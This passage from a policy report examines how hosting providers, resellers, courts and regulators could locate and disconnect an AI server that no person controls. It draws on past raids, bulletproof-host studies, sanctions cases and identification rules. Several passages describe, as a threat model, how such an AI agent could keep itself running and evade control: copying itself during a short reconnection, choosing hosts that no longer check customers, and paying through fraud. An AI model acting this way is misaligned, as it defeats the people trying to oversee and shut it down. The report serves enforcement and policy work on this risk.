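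The investigation began because the group left bills unpaid. An ownerless machine with enough money to pay its bills would give investigators much less reason to question the paperwork.

### The DigitalOne raid of 2011

At 1:15 a.m. on 21 June 2011, FBI agents entered a data centre in Reston, Virginia, where the Swiss host DigitalOne kept servers. The sites that went down included those of Curbed Network, a New York publisher (Kopytoff, 2011, *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline*). DigitalOne's chief executive said that the FBI wanted one customer's servers but took tens of others. At least 120 companies were still offline 35 hours later (Los Angeles Times, 2011, *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites*). Most of DigitalOne's customers were themselves hosts, each with hundreds or thousands of smaller customers, so the total was probably much higher.

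DigitalOne had no employees in the building at the time, as The Daily Beast noted in *FBI Seizes Web Servers* (2011). The company could not tell its customers which of them had lost machines. In an email quoted by the technology blog Daring Fireball (2011), an employee told one client that the FBI had taken three enclosures "possibly including your server". The company's own site and support service were also down because it could not restart its remaining servers.

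The company later gave a smaller number. Its chief executive told Marco Arment, who ran the reading service Instapaper, that agents had taken only one enclosure of 16 servers. Arment at first believed the FBI held nearly all of Instapaper's data. Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011) reports that he then concluded it had taken the server but not the hard drives. Nearly all of these details come from DigitalOne and its customers, because the FBI declined to comment.

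Servers of this kind slide into a shared enclosure that supplies their power and network connections, so agents who remove the enclosure take all 16 servers, whoever is using them. An eight-GPU server is a separate machine, usually with one customer, so police could remove it without taking anyone else's hardware. But that customer might have rented parts of it to other people.

The FBI had made a narrower seizure six months earlier, in December 2010, when it took a single server from Tailor Made Services, a Dallas host, while investigating attacks on PayPal (Raw Story, 2010). For police to be able to take a single AI server, a facility needs an up-to-date list of which customer uses each machine, its serial number and its place in the rack. Someone who can read the list also has to be available when police arrive, including at night.

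### Court orders that leave the hardware in place

Two months after the Core IP raid, a federal court used a less disruptive method against a web host. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Pricewert LLC* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found good cause to believe that Pricewert was hosting child sexual abuse material, malicious software and control servers for hijacked computers. Its order covered any company that housed Pricewert's servers and provided infrastructure such as power, which is roughly what a colocation provider does. The order applied whether Pricewert owned or leased the machines.

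The court told data centres to do three things immediately and without warning Pricewert:

- disconnect the machines from the internet and every other network
- secure the area around them
- suspend Pricewert's access credentials.

The order also required Pricewert's upstream providers to cut off the company's connection. Everyone had to keep their records, and officials could enter the buildings to check that the data centres had complied. The order did not require anyone to remove the machines or turn off their power.

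Nobody appeared for Pricewert at the hearing on 15 June, although a man who called himself its representative had indicated that someone would. The court issued the order anyway, noting evidence that the company operated through mail drops and shell companies and that its leaders were outside the United States. The authorities could use the same procedure against a machine with no owner to defend it, but they would need evidence of illegal conduct, as they had against Pricewert, and not just an owner who failed to respond.

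Uninvolved customers were still harmed, and two outsiders wrote to the court about what its first, temporary order had done to them. Within three days of that order, the judge told the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency that brought the case, to propose a quick way to help innocent third parties. Customers in this position at least know their equipment is still in the building, and a court can restore the connection without waiting for police to return anything.

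Courts can also act before anyone has identified a defendant. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued a temporary restraining order on 30 May against the unknown operators of BadBox 2.0, a network of hijacked devices. Google had applied in secret so that the operators would have no warning. A week later, the court extended the order to 27 June. Unlike the FBI's warrants in Dallas, the order restrained the operators' conduct and did not involve taking servers from a data centre.

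"Does" is a legal placeholder for people whose names the plaintiff does not know, so the plaintiff assumed there were people to find. If an AI agent had no operator, an order addressed only to its operators would have no effect. The order would also have to bind the data centre or network company, as the Pricewert order did, because their staff can disconnect the machine whether or not anyone controls it.

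## Resellers, offshore hosts and permissive hosts

A court can order a data centre to disconnect a machine, as one did in the Pricewert case, but the data centre may never have dealt with the machine's user. The user may have rented it from a reseller, a firm that rents space or machines from a provider and rents them out to its own customers. The reseller is then responsible for checking the user, while another company holds the machine.

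### How reselling separates the check from the machine

Suppose a colocation company rents ten racks to a hosting firm. The hosting firm installs its own servers and rents three of them to a reseller, which rents one to a small software company. Three contracts connect the colocation company to the software company, and each company usually knows only its direct customer.

| Company | What it knows | What it can do to the machine |
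|---|---|---|
| Colocation company | The hosting firm's name and payments, who visits, how much power the racks draw | Cut power and network cables |
| Hosting firm | The reseller's name and payments, the server's serial number and traffic | Restart, wipe or switch off the server |
| Reseller | The software company's name, payments and messages | Suspend the account, or ask the hosting firm to act |

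A yearly video call might not reveal that the software company's staff have all left, even if everyone answers truthfully. The hosting firm would call the reseller, and a real person there would say that a paying customer uses the server. Only the reseller knows whom to call next, but it is often the smallest firm in the chain, and it loses income if it finds that the software company has no staff left.

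Complaints also take longer to arrive. If each company gives the next one 48 hours to respond, six days pass before the colocation company learns that the software company has not replied.

Most reselling is ordinary business. Large hosts offer discounts on bulk orders, and resellers add support or simpler billing. Netrouting requires verification of its resellers but not of their customers, so a reseller could still accept customers without asking who they are.

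Other hosts have checked resellers much less carefully. For *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2017), Alrwais, Liao and colleagues applied to the reseller programmes of two legitimate hosting companies under a false name and address. One company confirmed the applicant's phone number by text message. The other asked for a phone call, which was mostly a sales pitch. Within days, the researchers had servers at both companies, for $79 and $215 a month. Two applications from a decade ago cannot show how common this is, but neither company had the reseller's real name or address, let alone those of the reseller's customers.

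### Bulletproof hosts inside legitimate networks

Bulletproof hosts used to run their own networks, so other networks could block all their traffic at once. Alrwais and colleagues studied how these hosts responded by reselling legitimate providers' services, which mixes their customers' traffic with everyone else's.

The study used the public registers that record who holds each block of internet addresses. Providers are also supposed to record any smaller blocks they pass to customers. The study combined 25 snapshots of the registers, taken between December 2015 and August 2016, with records of which website names had pointed to which addresses and blocklists of known malicious addresses.

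They then trained software to recognise malicious blocks from 14 features, including the block's age, the share of its addresses in use, how quickly websites came and went, and its network's reputation. They trained it on 891 blocks that Spamhaus had linked to criminals and 818 blocks from large hosting companies. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some examples for testing, the software caught 98 per cent of the malicious blocks, and 1.5 per cent of the blocks it flagged were innocent.

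Each snapshot contained about 192,000 blocks that seemed to host websites. The software flagged roughly 20,000 of them per snapshot and 39,000 in total, across 3,200 networks. Fifty networks contained more than half of the flagged blocks.

These counts are estimates. The researchers also bought services from bulletproof hosts, and the software flagged only a third of the 21 blocks where those services ran. Some of those blocks may have contained mostly honest customers, since one belonged to Amazon. In a manual check of 20 flagged blocks, one had been flagged by mistake.

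A simpler count supports the same conclusion. The researchers examined 30,000 blocklisted addresses over three days in July 2016 and found only 50 in networks reputed to be bulletproof hosts. About 80 per cent of the addresses were in blocks that a provider had passed on or set aside within its own range.

This method would probably miss an ownerless AI server. Such a server might use one address for months and host no short-lived websites, so it would look like an ordinary customer's server.

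### The MaxiDed databases

In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a company registered in the Caribbean state of Dominica that openly advertised servers for abusive uses. They arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator, and seized its servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analyses the company's databases, which cover January 2011 to the shutdown. Two of the researchers worked for the Dutch police.

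To find out whether MaxiDed's staff had falsified the records, the researchers compared them with a police wiretap lasting more than two years, with archived copies of the company's website and with its suppliers' prices. The records were largely consistent with all three. A check on payments was less conclusive, because only 17 of 31 recorded transactions matched data from the payment company WebMoney.

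MaxiDed ran a marketplace on which 14 outside merchants listed servers from ordinary hosting companies at a markup. It owned no network itself. When a customer paid in advance, the merchant rented the server from the hosting company, and MaxiDed kept 20 per cent. Customers did not know that the merchants existed. The hosting companies dealt with the merchants, often as ordinary retail buyers, and had no visible link to MaxiDed.

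Noroozian and colleagues report the scale of the business:

- The merchants and MaxiDed listed 56,113 server packages over seven years. Of these, 14,931 explicitly allowed some kind of abuse, but customers bought only about a fifth of those.
- The servers came from 394 upstream providers. Fifteen of them hosted half of the abuse-permitting servers that customers bought.
- Of 308,396 registered users, many of them apparently created artificially, 6,782 bought server packages. About two-thirds of these buyers chose at least one package that allowed abuse.
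- At its peak, the company managed 1,620 active servers.
- Revenue was $3.4 million. About $280,000 was left after payments to merchants and suppliers, before wages, offices and equipment.

Dedicated servers were cheap even when the package allowed abuse, at a median of $146 a month compared with $95 when it did not. Customers bore most of the risk, because MaxiDed gave no refund when an upstream provider shut a server down. Upstream providers shut down about 19 per cent of all servers before the lease ended. Customers with the riskiest uses typically leased for a month at a time, so they lost little money if this happened.

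The databases also exposed a weakness in the method used by Alrwais and colleagues. Noroozian and colleagues took ten abuse-permitting servers from each of 22 reputable upstream providers and looked up their addresses in the public registers. Only 24 per cent of the entries showed that the provider had passed the address to someone else, and none named MaxiDed. Software that searches those registers for suspicious resellers would have missed the rest.

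The researchers went through the points at which someone could have disrupted the business:

| Point of pressure | What the databases showed | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream providers | Fifteen supplied half the servers, but hundreds of others were available | Unlikely to work, because merchants could switch |
| Merchants | Two listed 89% of the abuse-permitting packages | Promising, but outsiders could hardly have identified them |
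| Payment companies | WebMoney handled most early revenue; Bitcoin was catching up by 2018 | Workable earlier, harder with cryptocurrency |
| Blocklists | They listed few of the abusive addresses | Generally ineffective |
| Operating costs | Profit margins were very thin | Possibly effective |
| The marketplace itself | Police closed it | Effective, but hard to repeat often |

A 9 per cent increase in MaxiDed's recorded costs would have eliminated its $280,000 profit. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that a credible threat of prosecution could raise such hosts' costs by forcing them to hide. But MaxiDed's operators also ran a file-sharing service on servers from the marketplace. The service, a major source of child sexual abuse material, made a profit of about $4.4 million and left about $400,000 of its MaxiDed bills unpaid. The operators might therefore have kept the marketplace open even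 at a loss, as they did in 2017.

### Foreign location, few questions and criminal intent

"Offshore host" can mean a host in another country, one that asks customers few questions, or one that knowingly serves criminals. A provider can be any one of these without being the others, and each calls for a different response.

A foreign address alone is weak evidence of anything. DigitalOne was a Swiss company with servers in Virginia and mostly ordinary customers. A company's registered address may be far from its machines. Slides from a 2018 meeting of RIPE, a forum for network operators, describe bulletproof hosts with companies registered in Belize, Panama or the Seychelles, operators in Ukraine or Russia, and servers using European and North American IP addresses. The servers on which MaxiDed permitted abuse were mainly in Moldova, followed by Russia, the United States, Ukraine and the Netherlands.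 For an investigator, the machine's location matters more than the company's because it determines which country's police can remove the machine.

A host may ask few questions just because checks cost money and put off customers. The two companies that accepted a reseller with a false name and address were legitimate businesses. Security firm Recorded Future's report *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* criticises upstream providers that act against abusive customers only when the law compels them, and attributes this to their wish to stay neutral about what their customers do. Such providers may respond slowly to complaints without wanting criminal business.

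A host's intent is the hardest thing to establish. CISA and its partners reserve the term "bulletproof" for providers that knowingly and intentionally market to cybercriminals. Silent Push, a security company, applies it to any host that resists or fails to respond to legitimate complaints. That definition is easier for outsiders to apply, but it could include a two-person firm that has stopped reading complaints.

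MaxiDed's records contain direct evidence of a kind that investigators rarely have before a raid. In one exchange, a customer said that a server had been running attack software and the control system for a network of hijacked machines, and asked for a fresh installation, which the administrator provided.

An ownerless machine can run in any country where a host does little to check its customers. A regulator that acted only against foreign companies or proven criminals would miss a domestic provider that rents an AI server to a company no person controls. It would also burden foreign hosts that check their customers well.

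### The market in 2026

In *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), Intel 471, a security company that follows criminal forums, describes a market that has become more fragmented as arrests and sanctions have hit its best-known sellers. Some former resellers now sell under their own names. One established seller appears to have stopped advertising publicly, possibly to serve only referred customers. Intel 471 expects more of these moves, and more interruptions and name changes. It also notes that new sellers may hide their operations less well, which would help investigators.

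In the mid-2000s, sellers relied on renting out physical servers in countries with weak laws on computer crime. Criminals now typically rent virtual private servers, which are shares of a physical machine, from ordinary cloud and hosting companies, and can discard one and rent another in minutes.

This evidence comes from criminals' advertisements and from network traffic, so it covers sellers who want to attract criminals. A permissive host that advertises only to ordinary businesses would not appear in it.

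### AI servers and customers' own hardware

Neither Intel 471 nor Noroozian and colleagues describes a bulletproof host offering AI servers. MaxiDed let customers ask for more powerful hardware, but the median price of the dedicated servers on which it permitted abuse was $146 a month. Housing and powering one H100 server costs 28 times as much, excluding the server itself. The market is also moving towards small virtual servers, which are even further from what a large AI model needs.

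There is slightly more evidence on customers' own hardware. In May 2026, Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers in a case involving two hosting companies, WorkTitans and MIRhosting. Investigators suspect MIRhosting of supporting a sanctioned host, but the company denies supporting illegal activity. VPN Central's *Dutch authorities seize 800 servers in Russia-linked hosting investigation*, relaying another outlet's report, says that MIRhosting supplied colocation as well as network connections, which would mean it also housed customers' equipment. The two Dallas firms that the FBI raided in 2009 were colocation businesses too, though prosecutors charged their owners with defrauding suppliers.

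It is therefore plausible that some colocation operators "don't ask too many questions", as a commenter imagined in 2024, but there is still no documented case of one housing AI servers for an unknown owner. The lack of cases is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because researchers study these hosts through spam, malware and attacks, and a rack of accelerators that produced none of these would not attract their attention.

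### Blocklists and network filtering

A blocklist is a list of addresses whose traffic other networks refuse. Listing a machine's address leaves the machine running but makes it less useful. Blocklists are fast and inexpensive, and they need no court approval.

Blocklist coverage has been poor. In 2017, MaxiDed's customers hosted websites on 906 addresses, and the most successful of the blocklists that Noroozian and colleagues checked for that year listed 40 of them. Alrwais and colleagues found that Spamhaus's manually compiled list of whole address blocks contained 101 entries over nine months, compared with the 39,000 blocks that their own software flagged.

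Every large network has an autonomous system number, which identifies it to other networks. Blocking a whole number catches more than filtering smaller units, but CISA warns that it can cut off legitimate customers, because bulletproof hosts spread their machines thinly over many networks. A host can also get a new number within two to five business days and move its addresses to it.

As a middle course, the joint guidance recommends that internet providers keep a regularly reviewed list of addresses they are highly confident are malicious, record their reasons for each filter and give customers a way to object. Providers could also agree on a code of conduct under which they block all of a network's malicious address ranges for, say, 90 days. They would then ask the network's operator to confirm that it had removed the abusive customers, and renew the block if it had done nothing. Providers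 could write the code into their traffic-exchange contracts to give themselves a reason to enforce it against one another.

These measures are partly meant to push criminals towards hosts that respond to complaints. That would help with an ownerless AI server only if someone had a complaint to make.

### Disconnection, sanctions and seizure

Authorities and network companies have used stronger measures against several well-known hosts, with very different results.

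| Host | Measure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| McColo, California | Two upstream providers disconnected it in November 2008 | Worldwide spam fell by more than half and took about four months to recover |
| CyberBunker, Germany | Police raided its building in September 2019 | The host closed for good |
| Zservers, Russia | Sanctions in February 2025; Dutch police seized 127 servers within days | The seized machines stayed offline; the effect on its other servers is unclear |
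| Aeza, Russia | US sanctions in July 2025 | The host moved addresses to another company, which the US sanctioned in November |
| Media Land, Russia | Sanctions in November 2025 | Its operator's service kept running until April 2026 |
| Stark Industries, with servers in the Netherlands | EU sanctions in May 2025 | The servers ran under a new name until investigators seized more than 800 a year later |

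McColo was unusually exposed because it housed the control servers of several large networks of hijacked computers and depended on two companies for most of its internet connection. Both cut it off after the journalist Brian Krebs presented them with evidence. A few days later, McColo briefly got back online through another provider, and the operators of one spam network used those hours to shift control to servers elsewhere. An AI agent in the same position could use a short reconnection to copy itself. A provider that disconnects a machine should therefore make sure that any other companies connecting it to the internet do the same.

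Later hosts learned to use more suppliers. Media Land's operator, who is known as yalishanda, ran a service that spread its front-end machines over 19 hosting companies, according to Intel 471, so no single company could have disconnected the whole service. The operator regularly replaced these machines, which relayed visitors to hidden servers.

Sanctions prohibit people and companies in the sanctioning country from doing business with the host. They can cut it off from banks, suppliers and legitimate customers without a police raid, which makes them useful against an operator in a country that will not extradite. However, sanctions lists identify hosts by name, and a host can change its name faster than governments can update the list.

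News of the EU sanctions on the host Stark leaked nearly two weeks early, and in that time its assets passed to WorkTitans, a Dutch company, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). WorkTitans got its whole internet connection through MIRhosting, which the sanctions had not covered. webhosting.today (2026) reports that researchers matched technical fingerprints from before and after the transfer and concluded that the same physical machines were still running.

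Willkie (2026), a law firm's summary of the investigators' statement, puts the transfer shortly after the EU imposed the sanctions. But the head of MIRhosting told KrebsOnSecurity that the transfer was complete before the sanctions were imposed and that nobody meant to evade them. If he is right about the date, the transfer may have been lawful, although supplying a sanctioned person afterwards would not be. The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* notes that the investigation is still open.

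The seizure took the machines that investigators removed out of operation, which the sanctions had not done. It also hurt customers indiscriminately. The successor company told its customers that the data on their servers was permanently lost.

Media Land's history raises doubts about whether arresting a host's operator without seizing the machines will shut down the service. In late April 2026, a customer complained on a criminal forum that the service had been down for days. A Russian court record showed that the operator was under house arrest on payment fraud charges, so the sanctions seem not to have caused the outage. Of the 2,240 customer websites Intel 471 had been tracking, 1,439 were still active in June, and 1,156 of those still used machines known to belong to Media Land.

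Intel 471 describes about 80 per cent of the infrastructure and websites as still operating, but that is a percentage of only the websites that had stayed active. The share of the original 2,240 is 52 per cent. Some of the others would probably have closed anyway, because criminal websites are often short-lived.

Intel 471 offers two explanations for the surviving half. Someone else may have taken over, or customers may have kept using services that were already set up, with no operator involved. The second would come close to an ownerless machine, since hosting companies would have kept servers running for a customer who had stopped managing them. Prepaid rent could explain why the hosts noticed nothing. This is conjecture, and the websites certainly still had users.

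The police action against CyberBunker was the most complete success. The host occupied a former military bunker, so police could seize the building and servers and arrest the people running it at the same time. In 2021 a German court convicted eight defendants of forming or belonging to a criminal organisation. It did not convict them of aiding their customers' crimes, because prosecutors had not proved, even with hundreds of servers as evidence, that the defendants knew about the particular offences. The investigation took years, so this method would be hard to repeat against a market of small sellers.

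### What carries over to AI servers

Nearly all of these actions began when people received spam, lost money or had their systems attacked, and they or their security companies traced the damage to a host. An AI server that answered questions for paying users would give nobody a reason to trace it. Even MaxiDed's customers who bought servers for abuse mostly kept them for the full lease, and a server that drew no complaints should last longer.

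An AI agent whose server draws no complaints also has little use for a bulletproof host. It would pay extra for protection it doesn't need, and it would share racks and IP addresses with criminals who attract the police. The customers in the Dutch case lost their data regardless of what they had been doing. An agent that wanted to stay online would do better with an ordinary host that no longer checks what its customers do, or with a reseller of such a host. Lists of bulletproof hosts are therefore a poor guide to where an ownerless AI server might be, unless the agent pays its bills through fraud or extortion, since its victims can then complain.

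An AI server is easier to act against than most criminal hosting because the hardware is expensive. MaxiDed's customers could abandon a $146 server and order another the same day. A colocated eight-GPU server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars new, so its owner cannot easily replace it, and moving it takes people and a vehicle. If police seize the server, the owner loses the investment. If the facility disconnects it, it stays in the rack while investigators identify who is behind it.

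That advantage is smaller for bare-metal servers. The customer loses only the prepaid rent, and an agent could move its software to another rented machine, although a second AI server is harder to find than a virtual server. Heavy hardware can also change owners on paper. The Stark servers stayed in place while their registered owner changed, and a company that owned an AI server could be sold just as quietly. A facility could guard against this by requiring customers to report changes of ownership and repeating its checks on the new owner.

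A reseller the size of MaxiDed would depend on a customer with the 20-server installation from the 2024 exchange for most of its income. The installation would cost more than $82,000 a month in space and electricity alone, while MaxiDed took in about $61,000 a month from all its customers in its best year. The reseller would know the customer was unusual but would have a strong financial reason not to ask questions. Its upstream provider would have less at stake and would be a better judge of the customer.

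AI servers are few enough that an upstream provider could practically check every reseller's customers, which would be far too expensive for ordinary web servers. The provider could require resellers to name the final user of each AI server, then hold the yearly half-hour video call with that user itself. Resellers would object that the provider could then poach their customers. To prevent this, an independent verification firm could hold the names, make the calls, and tell the provider only whether each machine had passed. A dishonest reseller could still supply a stand-in, but it would have to do so for each machine and keep the same person available every year.

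## Writing identification rules that reach colocation

Few colocation companies would hold yearly calls with their resellers' customers if their competitors did not have to. A law could require the calls of all of them, but governments have mostly drafted customer-identification rules for cloud rental. The test for each rule below is whether it would require a provider that supplies only space and power to identify its customers.

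### The US proposal of January 2024

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. It would require American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), the trade term for rented computing power, to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

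Under the proposed definition, an IaaS product provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" on which customers can run software they choose. The customer "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware". The definition includes bare-metal servers as an example, so it covers hosts that rent out whole machines.

The definition of covered services appears to exclude colocation, because colocation customers control all of their hardware and the facility provides no processing or storage. BIS's commentary supports this reading. It describes the covered services as ones where the customer contracts with someone else for access to hardware, and it excludes domain-name registration because a registrar supplies no computing resources. A colocation facility, which supplies racks and electricity, doesn't supply any either.

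A regulator could argue that the proposal covers colocation, but would have to argue against the agency's own explanation. They could point out that many facilities also sell a network connection, that the list of resources includes "networks", and that the word "typically" allows for customers who do control the hardware. DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*, a law firm's summary, says the proposal covers data centres where the provider hosts computers dedicated to one client, which could loosely describe colocation. The argument would be even weaker against a facility that supplied no network connection.

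The proposal would still cover some machines in a colocation building, because a bare-metal host that rented racks there would have to check the identities of its own foreign customers. It would not cover a customer that installs and uses its own server.

Providers would collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, e-mail address, phone number and the IP addresses used to log in. They could verify identity through documents or other methods, as long as they reached a reasonable belief that they knew who the customer was. They would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

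If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 per cent or who "exercises substantial control". The ownership test can identify no one, for example when five shareholders own 20 per cent each. The control test is more relevant to an ownerless machine, but it concerns control of the company, not of its server. BIS also had not settled what "substantial control" meant and asked the public for comments.

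A larger weakness for this purpose is the proposal's exemption for "U.S. persons", a term that includes American companies and anyone located in the United States. If a customer and all its beneficial owners are U.S. persons, the provider only has to establish that fact and has no further duties. The Dallas fraud group of 2009, which paid people to pose as directors of shell companies, could probably have claimed this exemption.

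The reseller duties are stricter than any the hosts described earlier impose on themselves. American resellers would count as providers and have to run their own checks. A provider could deal with a foreign reseller only if the reseller had a written identification programme that met the same standards. The provider would have to give that programme to the Commerce Department within ten days of a request. If evidence showed that the reseller was not following the programme, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

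In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed, and Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn it since. The foreign-reseller duties also rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The basic identity check rests on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021.

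### India's 2022 directions

In April 2022 the Indian government's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) issued directions that apply to data centres, virtual private server providers, cloud providers and virtual private network (VPN) services. The directions do not limit "data centres" to companies that own the servers inside, so on a plain reading they cover colocation.

These providers have to register:

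- the customer's validated name, address and contact numbers
- the dates of hire and the internet addresses the customer uses
- the e-mail address, internet address and time recorded at sign-up
- the purpose for which the customer is hiring the service
- the customer's "ownership pattern".

Providers must keep the information for at least five years after the customer leaves. The duty covers both domestic and foreign customers, which removes the main gap in the American proposal. However, the directions require providers to validate only the customer's name, address and contact numbers. They don't specify how far up a chain of companies the ownership pattern must go. They also don't require the provider to check again later, so an Indian company whose staff had all left would remain correctly registered.

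CERT-In gave providers until late September 2022 to start validating customer details. It does not appear to have published figures on how many data centres comply. The visible reaction came from VPN companies, which advertise that they keep few records. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India that summer, and ExpressVPN kept serving Indian users from machines abroad. A colocation company cannot leave as easily because its building holds its customers' hardware, though those customers could still put their next server in another country.

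The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian civil-liberties group, objected that the directions required providers to collect and store too much personal information, when India had no general data-protection law. The objection is strongest for VPN users, many of whom want privacy for ordinary reasons. A company that installs an AI server has a weaker claim to anonymity, and usually identifies itself to the facility anyway.

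### The Remote Access Security Act

Two versions of a US bill, the Remote Access Security Act, show how much can depend on a definition. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. The Act would give BIS clear authority over remote use, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS.

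The House version defines remote access as access by a foreign person to an item under US jurisdiction "through a network connection, including the internet", according to the official summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). This wording appears to cover a German company that logs in from Berlin to an AI server it owns in a Dallas colocation facility, even though no cloud provider is involved.

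The Senate version covers access "through a cloud infrastructure service" from outside the United States, as congress.wiki (2025) summarises it. It applies only to "foreign persons of concern", chiefly governments, companies and people connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The German company would fall outside it on both counts. A Chinese company with a server in the same rack would be a foreign person of concern, but it would still not be using a cloud infrastructure service.

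The Senate text defines that term using the IaaS definition from NIST, the US standards agency, under which the customer does not manage or control the underlying infrastructure. This is less flexible than the Commerce Department's wording, which includes the qualifiers "typically" and "most". IAPS considers the Senate definition too narrow and recommends adding managed platforms, where customers train models without renting a machine directly. That change would not cover colocation, where customers control more of the hardware than cloud customers do.

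Neither definition would by itself require a facility to identify anyone, because the Act would give BIS powers and BIS would then have to write a rule requiring it. Under the House wording, BIS could try to extend that rule to colocation companies with foreign customers, but under the Senate wording, those companies could argue that BIS had no authority to do so. Neither version would cover an American company with an American server, even if nobody was running the company.

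The House passed its version of the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate bill had gone to the banking committee in December 2025. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that the Act had still not cleared the Senate by 17 November 2026. The Act will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

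### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS issued an interim final rule before the Act became law. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 18 January, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries.

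The rule puts pressure on data centres mainly through their suppliers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from restricted countries and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, stating that if the data centre withholds the information, the law presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has a commercial reason to identify its customers.

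Accounts differ on how directly the duty applies to the data centres. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in the listed countries must identify their end users. Jones Day writes that foreign data centres are expected under the regulations to carry out checks. The difference may matter little to a company that depends on American chips, but it would matter to a facility that buys none because its customers bring their own.

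The rule's treatment of colocation is unclear for a similar reason. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "remote access" and that it imposes obligations on companies that possess the hardware after export, such as data-centre operators. In a sense, a colocation facility possesses a customer's server, because the server is in its building. But the licence requirement concerns data centres that provide access to computing power, and when a facility supplies only space and electricity, its customer provides that access.

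The threshold makes the question academic for small installations. The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of chip speed used in export law. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. At roughly 16,000 units per chip, the threshold works out as follows:

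| Installation | Accelerators | Approximate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 server | 8 | 128,000 | 1% |
| The 20-server installation from the 2024 exchange | 160 | 2.56 million | 21% |
| Smallest number of H100 servers to reach it | 752 | 12 million | 100% |

The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading servers across sites. Its high threshold suits a rule aimed at large-scale rental, which is a different problem from a single server that nobody controls. IAPS cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s.

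Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to learn about their customers' customers. Such a requirement would be worth copying in a rule for smaller installations. The paper also warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to this information, which is the same difficulty an upstream provider has with its resellers.

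The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed new authority. If a court found that BIS did need new authority, it could strike down the identification duties along with the licence requirement.

Malaysia is considering a simpler approach. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The government could then tell which buildings contained AI servers, including servers brought in by customers if the rule covered those too. It would still have to ask those data centres who controlled the servers.

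### Data-centre law in the EU and the UK

The NIS2 Directive of 2022, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services, covers colocation because its definition of a data-centre service includes the building, power supply and cooling. It sets security and incident-reporting duties for providers but does not generally require them to identify customers. It does require companies that register domain names to collect and verify their customers' details, so a provider in the EU may have to check someone buying a domain name more carefully than someone housing their own AI accelerators in its data centre.

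The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, takes a similar approach to data centres of one megawatt or more. It covers how well operators protect their services, not who their customers are. Sanctions law still applies in both places, but only to parties named on a sanctions list.

Applying the texts to the two kinds of provider, and to a local company with nobody behind it, gives these results:

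| Text | Facility that supplies only space and power | Bare-metal host | Local company with nobody behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, 2024 | Probably not covered | Covered | Exempt if its owners are also American |
| India's directions, 2022 | Covered | Covered | Registered once; no later check |
| Remote Access Security Act, House | Possibly, if BIS wrote a rule | Possibly, if BIS wrote a rule | Outside the Act |
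| Remote Access Security Act, Senate | Probably not | Possibly, if BIS wrote a rule | Outside the Act |
| US rule, November 2026 | Unclear | Covered above 12 million TPP | Outside the rule unless it serves restricted companies |
| NIS2 and the UK bill | No duty to identify customers | No duty to identify customers | No check |

### Whether identification would reduce abuse

The best-known objection comes from NSTAC, a committee of telecommunications and technology executives that advises the US president. Its *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that making IaaS providers verify foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. The White House requested the study in December 2022, and the committee examined the identity checks in the 2021 executive order as one of several issues. It finished the study before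 the Commerce Department published its proposal.

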